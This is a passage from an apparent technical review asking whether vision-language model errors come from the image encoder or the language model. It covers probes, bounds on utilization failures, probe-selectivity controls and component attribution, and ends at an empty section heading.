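Researchers have also raised MMVP scores without adding a second encoder. *Img-Diff* (2024) fine-tuned models on data about the differences between similar images. Li, Koh and Du gave the image more weight when LLaVA-1.5 chose its words, which raised the score about as much as interleaving two encoders had. A score of 36.0 per cent still leaves nearly two-thirds of the pairs wrong. CLIP passes on more than Tong and colleagues inferred, but nobody has shown that it passes on enough to answer every question in the set.

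### Reading the encoder directly

Fu and colleagues argued that the language model was responsible by comparing each whole system with its encoder alone. They used four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP (trained, like CLIP, on images with text) and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each system joined one of these to the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna, through a connector, the only part they trained. Because the encoders were unchanged, like CLIP in LLaVA, results for each encoder alone also apply to it inside the system.

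For each of six tasks, they devised a direct readout, a procedure that obtains an answer from the encoder's vectors without a language model. These are the results for DINOv2:

| Task | Direct readout | Readout accuracy | Full system | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same spot in another photograph of a scene (low-level matching) | most similar patch vector among four marked points | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
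| Find the same part on another object of its kind | as above | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find the part with the same function | as above | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two boxed objects is nearer | trained depth decoder, averaged over each box | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match a painting's style | most similar texture statistics of the patch vectors | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Pick the odd object out | summary vector least like the others | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

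Depth and style were the only tasks on which the full system did clearly better with the image than without it. The other three encoders showed the same large gap between readout and full system on nearly every task.

The encoders also ranked differently in the full systems. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the system built on it was not the best on any. Fu and colleagues warn that developers who prefer CLIP-type encoders because of full-system scores may have reached that preference too early. The warning is sensible, although the full-system ranking means little. On low-level matching, for example, the four systems scored between 17.0 and 28.7 per cent, all close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

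The researchers then looked for the cause in three places. First, they repeated the readouts on the connector's output and at every layer of the backbone for four of the tasks, to check whether either component destroyed the information. Accuracy generally held up. With DINOv2, however, it fell sharply at the last layer on two tasks, which the researchers attribute to the backbone's switch from carrying visual features to producing words.

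Next they tested whether the wording of the question was causing the failures. They placed one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and trained only those vectors on 1,000 examples of each task. If the backbone had only needed a better description of the task, this should have helped a great deal, but the gains were small and soon levelled off.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately on 5,000 examples of each task. They trained 16.7 million parameters in each module, which is the size of the whole connector. Tuning the backbone gave the largest gain on most tasks. On the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points, most visibly in the backbone's fourth layer.

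Tuning the backbone also did most to remove the habit of favouring certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this habit by the total variation distance between the system's choices and the correct answers,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) is the share of questions on which the system chooses letter a and q(a) is the share on which a is correct. On low-level matching, the average distance was 0.494 before tuning. It was 0.500 after tuning the encoder, 0.364 after tuning the connector and 0.121 after tuning the backbone.

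### What the readouts leave out

A direct readout has to do less than the full system. In the matching tasks, the researchers located the marked points themselves and compared only the vectors there. The full system received the two pictures stitched into one and had to find small red circles and their letters, interpret a long question and reply with the right letter. If the encoder blurred the letter "B", the system could fail because it lacked evidence about the label, even when the vectors at the points matched perfectly. The depth readout had a different advantage because its decoder was trained on depth images and used vectors from four levels of the encoder, while LLaVA-type connectors normally receive vectors from one.

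Stitching the pictures together does not fully explain the low scores. Fu and colleagues gave the odd-object task to three models that accept several pictures at once, and the best of them, Qwen-VL, scored 43.0 per cent, against 32.5 per cent for guessing. All four encoders scored higher than Qwen-VL by direct readout.

The fine-tuning experiment is the strongest part of their case. Tuning the backbone leaves the visual tokens unchanged, so any better use of the image afterward must rely on evidence the tokens already contained. The experiment therefore shows that the backbone was not using all the evidence it received, but not that the backbone caused the problem, because the module that is easiest to repair may not be the one at fault. For example, the backbone may have learned during tuning to give more weight to a direction that the connector had shrunk.

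Matching the parameter counts doesn't make the repairs equivalent either. The 16.7 million parameters make up the entire connector but only about 0.2 per cent of the backbone. In the backbone, they can act on many layers and on the words of the question, which neither the encoder nor the connector receives in these systems.

The frozen design makes the encoder comparison clean, but it leaves the backbone untrained on images, unlike those of most released systems. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the system, and again found better accuracy from the encoder than from the full system. They noted an exception with InternVL. On tasks where its encoder's readout was poor, the full system could not make up for it, so better use of visual information would not have been enough.

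### Dog breeds, counting, and left and right

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, examined several kinds of task in the same models. They trained linear probes at three points (the encoder's output, the connector's output and the backbone's output) and also scored the written answers. As a control, they trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these did little or no better than guessing. The results for LLaVA-1.5 7B depend heavily on the task:

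| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Backbone probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder is good enough for recognition and counting, and that the language side is responsible for the errors. For dog breeds, the gap between the probes and the full model is too large to dismiss, but the probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of every breed in the test. Only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerns dog breeds. The visual tokens for two breeds may be easy to tell apart even if training never linked them to the breeds' names. Chandhok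 and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and attribute the problem to the joint training of connector and backbone. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, enlarging the backbone from 7 to 34 billion parameters helped only partly, raising the score on breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 per cent while the encoder probe stayed at about 90.

The backbone probe's low result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe used the backbone's final output, where Fu and colleagues also saw some visual information become harder to decode. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that differences in decodability between layers do not show that information was lost.

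On spatial relations, the order is reversed, and Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder. This cannot be right as it stands, because the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave correct written answers to 74.0 per cent of the spatial questions, while the probe on its encoder scored 50.5 per cent. Vicuna without any image scored 25.6 per cent, the same as guessing, so most of LLaVA's correct answers must have come from the image.

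The likely culprit is the way the researchers prepared the vectors for the probe. They averaged the patch vectors z₁ to zₙ of each image into one,

z̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ,

and this average stays the same however the patches are rearranged. If a picture of a dog to the left of a cat differs from its mirror image mainly in which patches come first, averaging removes most of the difference. LLaVA-1.5's backbone receives the patches in order and can use it. The results of Li, Koh and Du, whose left-right pairs LLaVA-1.5 mostly solved with the same encoder, point the same way. LLaVA-NEXT scored only 37.6 per cent on the spatial questions, so good use of this information is not automatic.

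### Supplying the correct coordinates

With charts, researchers can make repairs similar to those Nushi and colleagues made by hand, because people can write down what a model should have read from a chart. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made 768 simple scatter plots with up to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. They asked LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B to count the points, give a point's position, compute distances and means, and find the highest or lowest point. The models' average accuracy ranged from 55 to 69 per cent.

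LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often first listed the coordinates of the points, then calculated from the list. When the researchers gave each model the correct list, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially. These two models improved little or got worse with coordinates they had listed themselves. Both had trouble reading crowded plots, and got about 20 per cent of coordinates right in the most complex ones. InternVL3 read coordinates almost perfectly and gained little from the correct list.

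Tartaglini and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each object's position from the encoder's vectors, and tested them on combinations of coordinates left out of training. The probes were 100 per cent accurate for all three encoders, which shows that the position is present at the start. The correct list bypasses both encoder and connector, so the improvement shows that the backbone can do much of the later calculation. Together, these results place the main fault in the steps that turn visual vectors into stated coordinates.

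The paper calls this the handoff between vision and language, which covers both the connector and how the backbone processes the visual tokens. The three models behave differently there. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy drops sharply inside the backbone and does not recover, while in InternVL3 it stays fairly high. In LLaMA-3.2, which feeds the image into the backbone by cross-attention, accuracy rises gradually through the layers but does not reach the encoder's level.

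In activation patching experiments on the encoder, swapping only the patches that contain data points changed the answer every time at the first layer, but less often at deeper layers. By then the encoder had spread the relevant information to other patches as well, which might make the points hard to read.

Correct coordinates do not help with every task. All three models fell from 100 per cent accuracy at counting one point to zero at counting 16, even though InternVL3 could list the coordinates of nearly every point when asked. The researchers also made plots with 16 to 128 points and asked about overall patterns, such as the strength of a correlation or which of two clusters a point belongs to. Supplying the correct list consistently made the answers to these questions worse. A long list of numbers is a poor substitute for a picture for questions about overall shape, so supplying correct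 input counts as a repair only if the backbone can use it in that form.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the models' scores by 18 to 24 points, to between 78 and 86 per cent. Tartaglini and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of architectural constraints. That is possible, but they did not change the architecture, and a different training method might have raised the scores further.

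### Newer models

Models released since then still fail to report details that their encoders capture. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a coloured grid and asked them to write it as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour. With three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell to 35.0 per cent of cells on a 12-by-12 grid, close to the third expected from guessing. A small convolutional probe on its encoder's output recovered every cell of a 32-by-32 grid, as did a probe on InternVL3.5-8B's encoder.

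The researchers had trained the probe for this task, while the models had only their instructions. The models also had to write out the whole table, and their accuracy generally declined to the right and towards the bottom, as one would expect if they lost track of position. Comparing model sizes supports the conclusion that the language side is at fault. Qwen3-VL-32B uses the same type of encoder as the 8-billion version and got 62.4 per cent of the cells right on the 12-by-12 grid. GPT-5-mini transcribed no 9-by-9 grid without error, while Gemini 3 Flash transcribed 97.3 per cent of them correctly and failed completely only at 20 by 20. Nobody outside the companies can probe the vision components of those two models, so their results do not show which part is responsible.

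*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison between probe and system. It shows models an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, seen from two sides, and asks how many blocks there are of each colour. People gave the complete correct answer 93.3 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2 per cent of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, these were the results:

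| Method | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|
| Model as released | 3.0% |
| Probe on the visual tokens entering the backbone | 65.0% |
| Model after tuning LoRA weights in the backbone | 68.6% |
| Model as released, with the blocks drawn as flat tiles | 52.4% |

The probe and the tuned backbone were trained on the same 800 objects, and their scores are close. The released model's shortfall therefore seems to come from too little training in extracting this kind of fact from visual tokens, which a little more training can largely correct. The researchers kept the encoder frozen, so the tokens already contained enough information for at least 68.6 per cent of the answers. Before tuning, the backbone could already count colours in the easier flat-tile pictures.

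Training the backbone to extract a fact did not ensure that it would use the fact elsewhere. When asked which colours were most common, the tuned model was right 35.0 per cent of the time from the images, but 74.2 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it its own colour counts in text form.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) offers weaker support. It examines 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed when the image did. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished changed images from originals 72 to 79 per cent of the time, while the models' answers seldom changed. The paper subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But random guessing would be right half the time, so the gap could be as large as 50 points even if the encoders captured none of the changes.

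### Detail finer than a patch

The evidence that the language model is at fault comes mostly from tasks where the relevant detail is large enough for the encoder to capture: matching marked points, naming breeds, reading a simple chart and counting blocks. Evidence from tasks with very fine detail points to the encoder instead. Zhang and colleagues kept their pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, which the encoders divide into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each patch holds one cell of a 32-by-32 grid but four cells of a 64-by-64 grid.

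| Probe on the encoder of | 32 × 32 grid | 48 × 48 grid | 64 × 64 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 72.3% | 54.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 98.8% | 69.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |

Recovery depends on where cells fall relative to the patches, as well as on their density. Cells well inside a patch are easier to recover than cells that touch or cross its boundary, so a slightly coarser grid can give worse results than a finer one if more of its cells touch or cross patch boundaries. A stronger probe might recover more, but the probe alone probably doesn't explain a drop that follows the patch boundaries this closely. A larger picture would spread the same cells over more patches, but enlarging the picture barely helped LLaVA on MMVP, where the questions concern things like orientation and viewpoint, which don't depend on tiny details.

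The encoders also have blind spots, places in the picture where the probe keeps making mistakes whatever the size of the grid. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL's encoder with the SigLIP2 encoder its developers started from and found several of the same blind spots in both, so these faults probably originated in the encoder's own pretraining. Joint training still improved the encoder's score on the 32-by-32 grid from 75.4 to 100 per cent.

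A stronger encoder does not guarantee better answers. InternVL3.5-38B has an encoder with 6 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in InternVL3.5-14B, and its probe results are the best in the table. Yet on 12-by-12 grids, which both encoders represent almost perfectly, the larger system got 39.6 per cent of the cells right and the smaller one 46.2 per cent. The encoder was therefore not the limiting factor for either system on grids of that size. On 64-by-64 grids, however, even a perfect language model would lack some of the information it needed.

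Failures on three-dimensional shape and the details in MMVP seem to involve both the encoder and the language model. The best readout on the odd-object task scored only 59.8 per cent, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people consistently outperform vision encoders at judging shape. On MMVP, adding an encoder helped, and so did making better use of the existing one. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that most errors LLaVA and Qwen models make on questions about objects and their attributes are utilization failures.

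## What share of errors comes from each source, when the measuring probe can itself be wrong?

Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure what share of a model's errors were representation failures and what share were utilization failures. They also worked out how much those shares could change if their probe made mistakes.

For a wrong answer, let φ = 1 if the model's internal vectors contain enough evidence for the correct answer, and φ = 0 if they do not. The share of errors that are utilization failures is

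μ = P(φ = 1 | error).

Nobody can observe φ directly, so the researchers trained a probe and set M = 1 when it detects evidence for the correct answer. They estimated μ as the fraction of errors with M = 1. The estimate is exact if the probe is perfect or if its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

### From word ranks to a yes or a no

The probe is called VELens. Suppose the question is about the colour of a traffic light, and the light is red. Annotators have drawn a box around the light, which shows the researchers which visual tokens cover it. At every layer of the backbone, VELens uses the logit lens to rank the whole vocabulary for each of these tokens. It then compares the best-ranked spelling of "red" with the words for other colours:

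s = (competing entries that rank below "red") / (all competing entries).

If there are ten other colours with four spellings each, a token where "red" outranks 30 of those 40 entries scores 0.75. Averaging over the tokens in the box gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression combines the layer scores into a yes or no. The regression is trained on values that annotators marked as present or absent on each object.

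A second probe tests for the object itself. The version that worked best uses attention to measure how strongly the word for the object in the question attends to patches inside and outside the box. M equals 1 only if both probes give a positive result.

The researchers used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection of labelled scenes that average more than 17 objects each. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes, and listed the options in each prompt. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), roughly the probability that a correct value scores higher than an incorrect one. The best combination of the two probes reached 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Shape was the hardest attribute to detect, and the researchers suggest this is because a single patch can show colour or texture but not an outline.

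### A lower bound

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in which the probe detects the evidence | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound on utilization failures | 77.5% | 61.0% |

To derive the lower bound, consider only the errors. Negative probe results come partly from errors where the evidence is present and partly from errors where it is absent:

P(M = 0) = P(M = 0 | φ = 1) × μ + P(M = 0 | φ = 0) × (1 − μ).

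The first term on the right cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. Write β for P(M = 0 | φ = 0), the rate at which the probe correctly gives a negative result when the evidence is absent. Then

P(M = 0) ≥ β × (1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − P(M = 0)/β.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the usual correction:

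true share = (positive share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the rate of positive results when the disease is present, and specificity is the rate of negative results when it is absent. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant survey participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 per cent. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of β, the formula becomes the lower bound above. Assuming perfect sensitivity is cautious here, because the true share of utilization failures would be higher if the probe missed any evidence.

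Edwards and colleagues took both rates from a study that compared the rapid test with a laboratory test. No equivalent of the laboratory test exists for evidence inside a model, so Veikherman and colleagues had to find a substitute for β.

### How good does the probe have to be?

Their substitute is the rate at which the probe gave a negative result on degraded images. They made these images by adding noise inside the object's box, at a strength (30 per cent) that left the object recognisable. The bound holds if β, the probability that the probe gives a negative result when the evidence is truly absent, is at least as high as this rate. This condition is half of what they call the probe-dominance assumption.

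For the upper bound, the researchers blurred everything except the object to make it stand out. This raised detection for LLaVA only to 88.8 per cent, which puts the upper bound at roughly 95 per cent (0.844 divided by 0.888). The researchers acknowledge that this bound is not very informative.

In the published figures for LLaVA, the probe gave a negative result for 15.6 per cent of errors. For the lower bound to be 77.5 per cent, 0.156 divided by the rate of negative results on degraded images must equal 0.225, so that rate was about 69 per cent. The same calculation gives 77 per cent for Qwen. The next table shows how the bounds would change if the true β were different.

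| Correct negative results when evidence is absent (β) | Lower bound, LLaVA | Lower bound, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 67% |
| As on the degraded images (69% and 77%) | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| 60% | 74% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% | 40% |
| 30% | 48% | 0% |

Even if the probe gave a correct negative result only half the time, at least 69 per cent of LLaVA's errors would still be utilization failures. The conclusion for Qwen is less secure, because the bound no longer guarantees that most of its errors are utilization failures once β falls below 60 per cent.

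We can't infer β from the probe's high AUC. The AUC measures how well the probe distinguishes the correct colour from incorrect ones across the whole test set, whereas the bound depends on how often the probe still picks the correct colour when the object's own colour is missing from the vectors. If the probe had partly learned to predict colours from the object's surroundings, its AUC could be high while β was low.

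### Could the surroundings give the answer away?

A photograph might show a traffic light too small for the encoder to capture its colour, and a row of cars waiting in front of it with their brake lights on. Attention inside the encoder and backbone can mix information about the cars into the vectors for the traffic light, so "red" may outrank the other colours at those positions. VELens would then give a positive result, and the error would count as a utilization failure even though the colour of the light never entered the vectors.

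Vectors at an object's position carry information about its surroundings. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* compared the backbone's vectors for an object's patches with and without the background. Their average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, where 1 would mean that the background made no difference. *What do your logits know?* (2026) raises a related concern, that a photograph containing a table is also likely to contain a chair. Its experiments on natural photographs therefore add noise to the target object and to its surroundings separately.

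Veikherman and colleagues added noise only to the object, and their result at the strongest noise level is evidence against a large effect of context. At 90 per cent noise, the object was mostly destroyed and its surroundings were intact, yet the probe detected the correct answer in only 10.4 per cent of LLaVA's original errors. If truly missing evidence had the same effect as this noise, β would be about 90 per cent and the bound would rise to 83 per cent.

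However, noise may also change the vectors in ways that missing evidence does not. A patch full of random specks is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, and its vector may no longer be biased towards any colour implied by the scene. A patch showing a distant traffic light is ordinary, and its vector could encode "red" because of the brake lights. A better test would edit the photograph to switch off only the traffic light, then count how often the probe still detects "red". Until someone runs such a test, the lower bounds depend on a plausible but unproven assumption.

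Context can also work against the probe. If a banana is blue, its shape and surroundings suggest yellow, so a probe that detects "blue" is unlikely to be relying on them. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used 493 images of objects in altered colours to test whether the final layer of ten models favoured the colour in the image or the object's usual colour. Linear probes recovered the altered colour from early layers with an average AUC above 0.86, and did so almost equally well whichever answer the model favoured. This supports the view that models often have the evidence but fail to use it. It does not show how common such failures are in ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose images in which the visible colour conflicts with the usual one.

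Veikherman and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by changing the model's attention. At every layer, they multiplied the attention weights from text tokens to the visual tokens inside the object's box by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which VELens had detected the evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors. It also made 4.74 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong.

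The difference between 25.2 and 12 per cent suggests that VELens separates the two kinds of error to some extent. In some of the 12 per cent, the probe may have missed evidence that was there. Others may have been corrected by luck, which is fairly likely with only five shapes to choose from. About three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, perhaps because they needed a different intervention or because the evidence was in a form the backbone could not use.

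### What the two categories combine

VELens examines the visual tokens inside the language model, after they have passed through the connector. A negative result can mean that the encoder missed the colour, that the connector lost it, or that the colour is present in a form that the logit lens does not turn into a colour word. The 15.6 per cent of LLaVA's errors without detected evidence is therefore not an estimate of how often CLIP is at fault.

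A positive result does not show that the encoder worked well either, because the backbone may have worked out the attribute from several visual tokens, as it did for animal parts in the experiments by Takishita and colleagues. The layer at which the evidence appears also matters. In Qwen, evidence for colour and for the object rises sharply near the last layers. The question's tokens get information from the visual tokens through attention at each layer, and they get none after the last layer, so evidence that becomes readable only near the end may come too late to affect the answer. VELens counts such a case as a utilization failure, but it differs from one in which the backbone had the evidence early and did not use it.

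Some of the errors may come from the labels. The researchers merged detailed annotations into short lists of options, putting "octagonal" under triangular and "off white" under gray. If an annotator called a stop sign octagonal, the answer "round" counts as an error, although none of the five options describes the sign well. LLaVA answered 39.2 per cent of the questions wrongly on unaltered images, and the researchers do not report how many of these errors involved such doubtful labels.

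The percentages also apply only to questions about one visible attribute of one object. Veikherman and colleagues say that counting and spatial relations would need a different probe. They also point out that the two categories don't cover all the possibilities for questions that require outside knowledge, such as which company made a car. The model may see the car clearly but not know the manufacturer.

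### Seeing, recognising and knowing

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions of this kind, such as where an actor comes from or where a plant grows. They labelled each failure by testing the model's behaviour, then checked whether probes could predict the label before the model answered.

They first tested whether the model recognised the subject of the picture, for example by asking "Is the plant in the image [name]?" The model passed if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same general kind. If it failed, they labelled the case "unknown entity". If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. They labelled the case "unrecallable fact" if the model now answered correctly, because it could recall the fact when given the name but not from the picture.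 If it answered wrongly again, they labelled the case "unknown fact".

Very few ordinary pictures in these datasets were too poor to recognise, so the researchers created examples of missing visual evidence by blurring, compressing and otherwise degrading pictures until the model no longer recognised their subjects.

The questions came from PopVQA (celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings) and an iNaturalist-based set about plants and animals. The researchers removed every question that any of their models could answer with a blank white picture, which left 4,863 from PopVQA and 2,116 from the other set. The models were Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the range across these four models as a share of all questions, excluding the artificially degraded pictures.

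| Outcome | PopVQA | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |

On these questions, the most common problem was usually that the model could not supply a fact even when given the name. Neither a better encoder nor better use of the picture would help with that. We can therefore learn little from the shares of errors that Veikherman and colleagues found about a system whose users mainly ask for facts.

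Vo and colleagues then trained one probe for each decision and scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve. The score for random guessing varies by decision because it depends on how common the positive cases are.

| Decision | Best signal available before the answer | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the subject? | vector at the last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
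| If not, was the picture degraded? | vector at the last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| If so, will the answer be correct? | vectors at the last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| If not, does naming the subject help? | vectors at the last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 may show only that the probe can detect blur and noise, because all the pictures labelled as visual-evidence failures in that comparison, and none of the "unknown entity" pictures, were artificially degraded. Vo and colleagues say the result does not show that naturally occurring visual failures are solved. The score in the last row is close to chance, so the probes hardly distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it fails to recall.

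The researchers also used the predicted labels to choose a remedy for each case. GPT-5 cleaned up the picture, identified the subject, put the name into the question or supplied relevant facts, and the original model then tried again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. This gain is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the labels were right, because in most settings the largest share came from supplying facts, which could help with many kinds of error.

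The behavioural labels also have weaknesses. A model might recognise a moth well enough to reject three other names but not well enough to recall where that species lives. Vo and colleagues therefore call their labels operational rather than causal. The labels record which test a model passed or failed, which is easier to check than a claim about what its vectors contain.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

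A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model's vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a control for this in language models. The experimenter gives each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

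selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on the real task and 90 per cent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its success may be mostly memorisation. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity. Memorisation is a minor worry for VELens because each attribute probe uses only one number per layer.

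The control task is an imperfect measure of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. If accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the vectors should have made little difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is a poor stand-in for a real language task because its best solution is pure memorisation.

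Random labels also cannot reveal a probe that relies on the surroundings. Shuffling the colours breaks their link with both the traffic light and the brake lights, so a probe that uses the brake lights would fail the control task and appear highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the vectors genuinely encode the property. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, adds a more suitable control by comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of examples. For a traffic light, the equivalent would be a classifier that is shown the street with the light covered.

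A blank baseline can expose another misleading result. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, and trained probes on the model's vectors at the position where it begins its answer.

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Same probe, shuffled labels | Model's answers, real image | Model's answers, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
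| Left or right | 84.9% | 57% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 63% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 55% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below" questions, but the model answered them no better with the image than without it. The researchers conclude that the probe was reading the model's habit of answering "above". That explanation is incomplete, because the probe could not identify the correct answers from a habit that was the same for every question. The object names may have helped, since a lamp is usually above a table. Running the probe on vectors from the grey images would show how much of its accuracy came from the wording. VELens avoids this problem when it looks for an attribute, because the visual tokens do not depend on the question.

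For "in front or behind", the model did worse than chance with the image and close to chance without it, so it was using the image but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. This kind of error does not clearly fit an account that includes only missing evidence and unused evidence.

Even when a probe detects real visual evidence, the model may not rely on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier amnesic probing experiments, which removed the information a probe had found in a language model and then measured the model's performance. How well the probe worked did not reliably predict how much the model relied on that information.

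*Seen but Unsaid* tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, could match a squiggle in one picture with its exact copy among four squiggles in another. The model chose correctly 41 per cent of the time, while a probe at the position where the model gives its answer was correct 64 per cent of the time. A method that compared the vectors at the marked squiggles was correct every time. That method was already nearly perfect at the encoder's output because the copies had identical pixels, so its success depended more on the pictures than on the model.

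The paper then tested whether the signal behind the 64 per cent affected the model's answer. Removing that signal from the vectors, or doubling or quadrupling it, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The probe had found information about the correct answer, but the model's choice did not depend on it at that layer.

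## What do interventions inside the running system show?

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. To learn what determines an answer, an investigator therefore has to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Most experimenters begin by ablating one component at a time. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) instead ablated thousands of random sets of components and fitted a linear model to the results.

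### Component attribution

A component here can be any unit the investigator chooses, such as an attention head or one row of a weight matrix. Let z be one labelled image, and let f(z, C′) be the model's output on it after someone ablates the set of components C′. For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the margin as the output: the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A component attribution approximates this output by a sum over the components that remain:

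f(z, C′) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over every component i not in C′.

The weight wᵢ is component i's attribution for that image. To estimate the weights, the researchers repeatedly ablate a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components and record the margin each time. They then fit the weights by ordinary least squares.

An invented example shows how this works and where it fails. Three components affect whether a model calls a traffic light red or green. Attention heads A and B both copy the lamp's colour to the position where the answer forms, and either head alone is enough. Component C adds separate evidence from where the lamp sits on the traffic light. The linear column comes from a regression on all eight combinations of the three components, weighted equally.

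| Ablated | True margin for "red" | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |
| A only, or B only | 3 | 2 |
| C only | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | −1 | 0 |
| C and one of A or B | 1 | 0 |
| All three | −3 | −2 |

All three components receive a weight of 2. Yet ablating C alone lowers the margin by 2, while ablating A alone changes nothing because B compensates. A sum of separate weights cannot represent the fact that either A or B is enough, and the Shapley value hides such interactions in the same way.

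The weights also depend on how many components are ablated at once. Head A matters only when B is ablated too, so if each component is ablated independently with probability p, A's weight is 4p. That is 2 when p is 50 per cent and 0.2 when p is 5 per cent. C's weight is 2 in both cases.

To test their attributions, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of components and correlated the predicted margins with the actual ones. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 2,306 components, the average correlation was 0.74 when they ablated 10 per cent of the components, the same share as in the regression data, and 0.68 when they ablated 15 per cent. For an ImageNet classifier with 22,720 components, it was 0.65. The best alternative, ablating components one at a time, reached 0.34. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the researchers suggest that a linear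 form may not be expressive enough.

The weights were still good enough to guide repairs. CLIP's accuracy on pictures of household objects was 51 per cent when a misleading word such as "taxi" had been added to them. Ablating 300 of its 82,944 components, chosen by their attributions, raised this to 89 per cent without harming performance on ordinary pictures.

### What to put in place of the missing part

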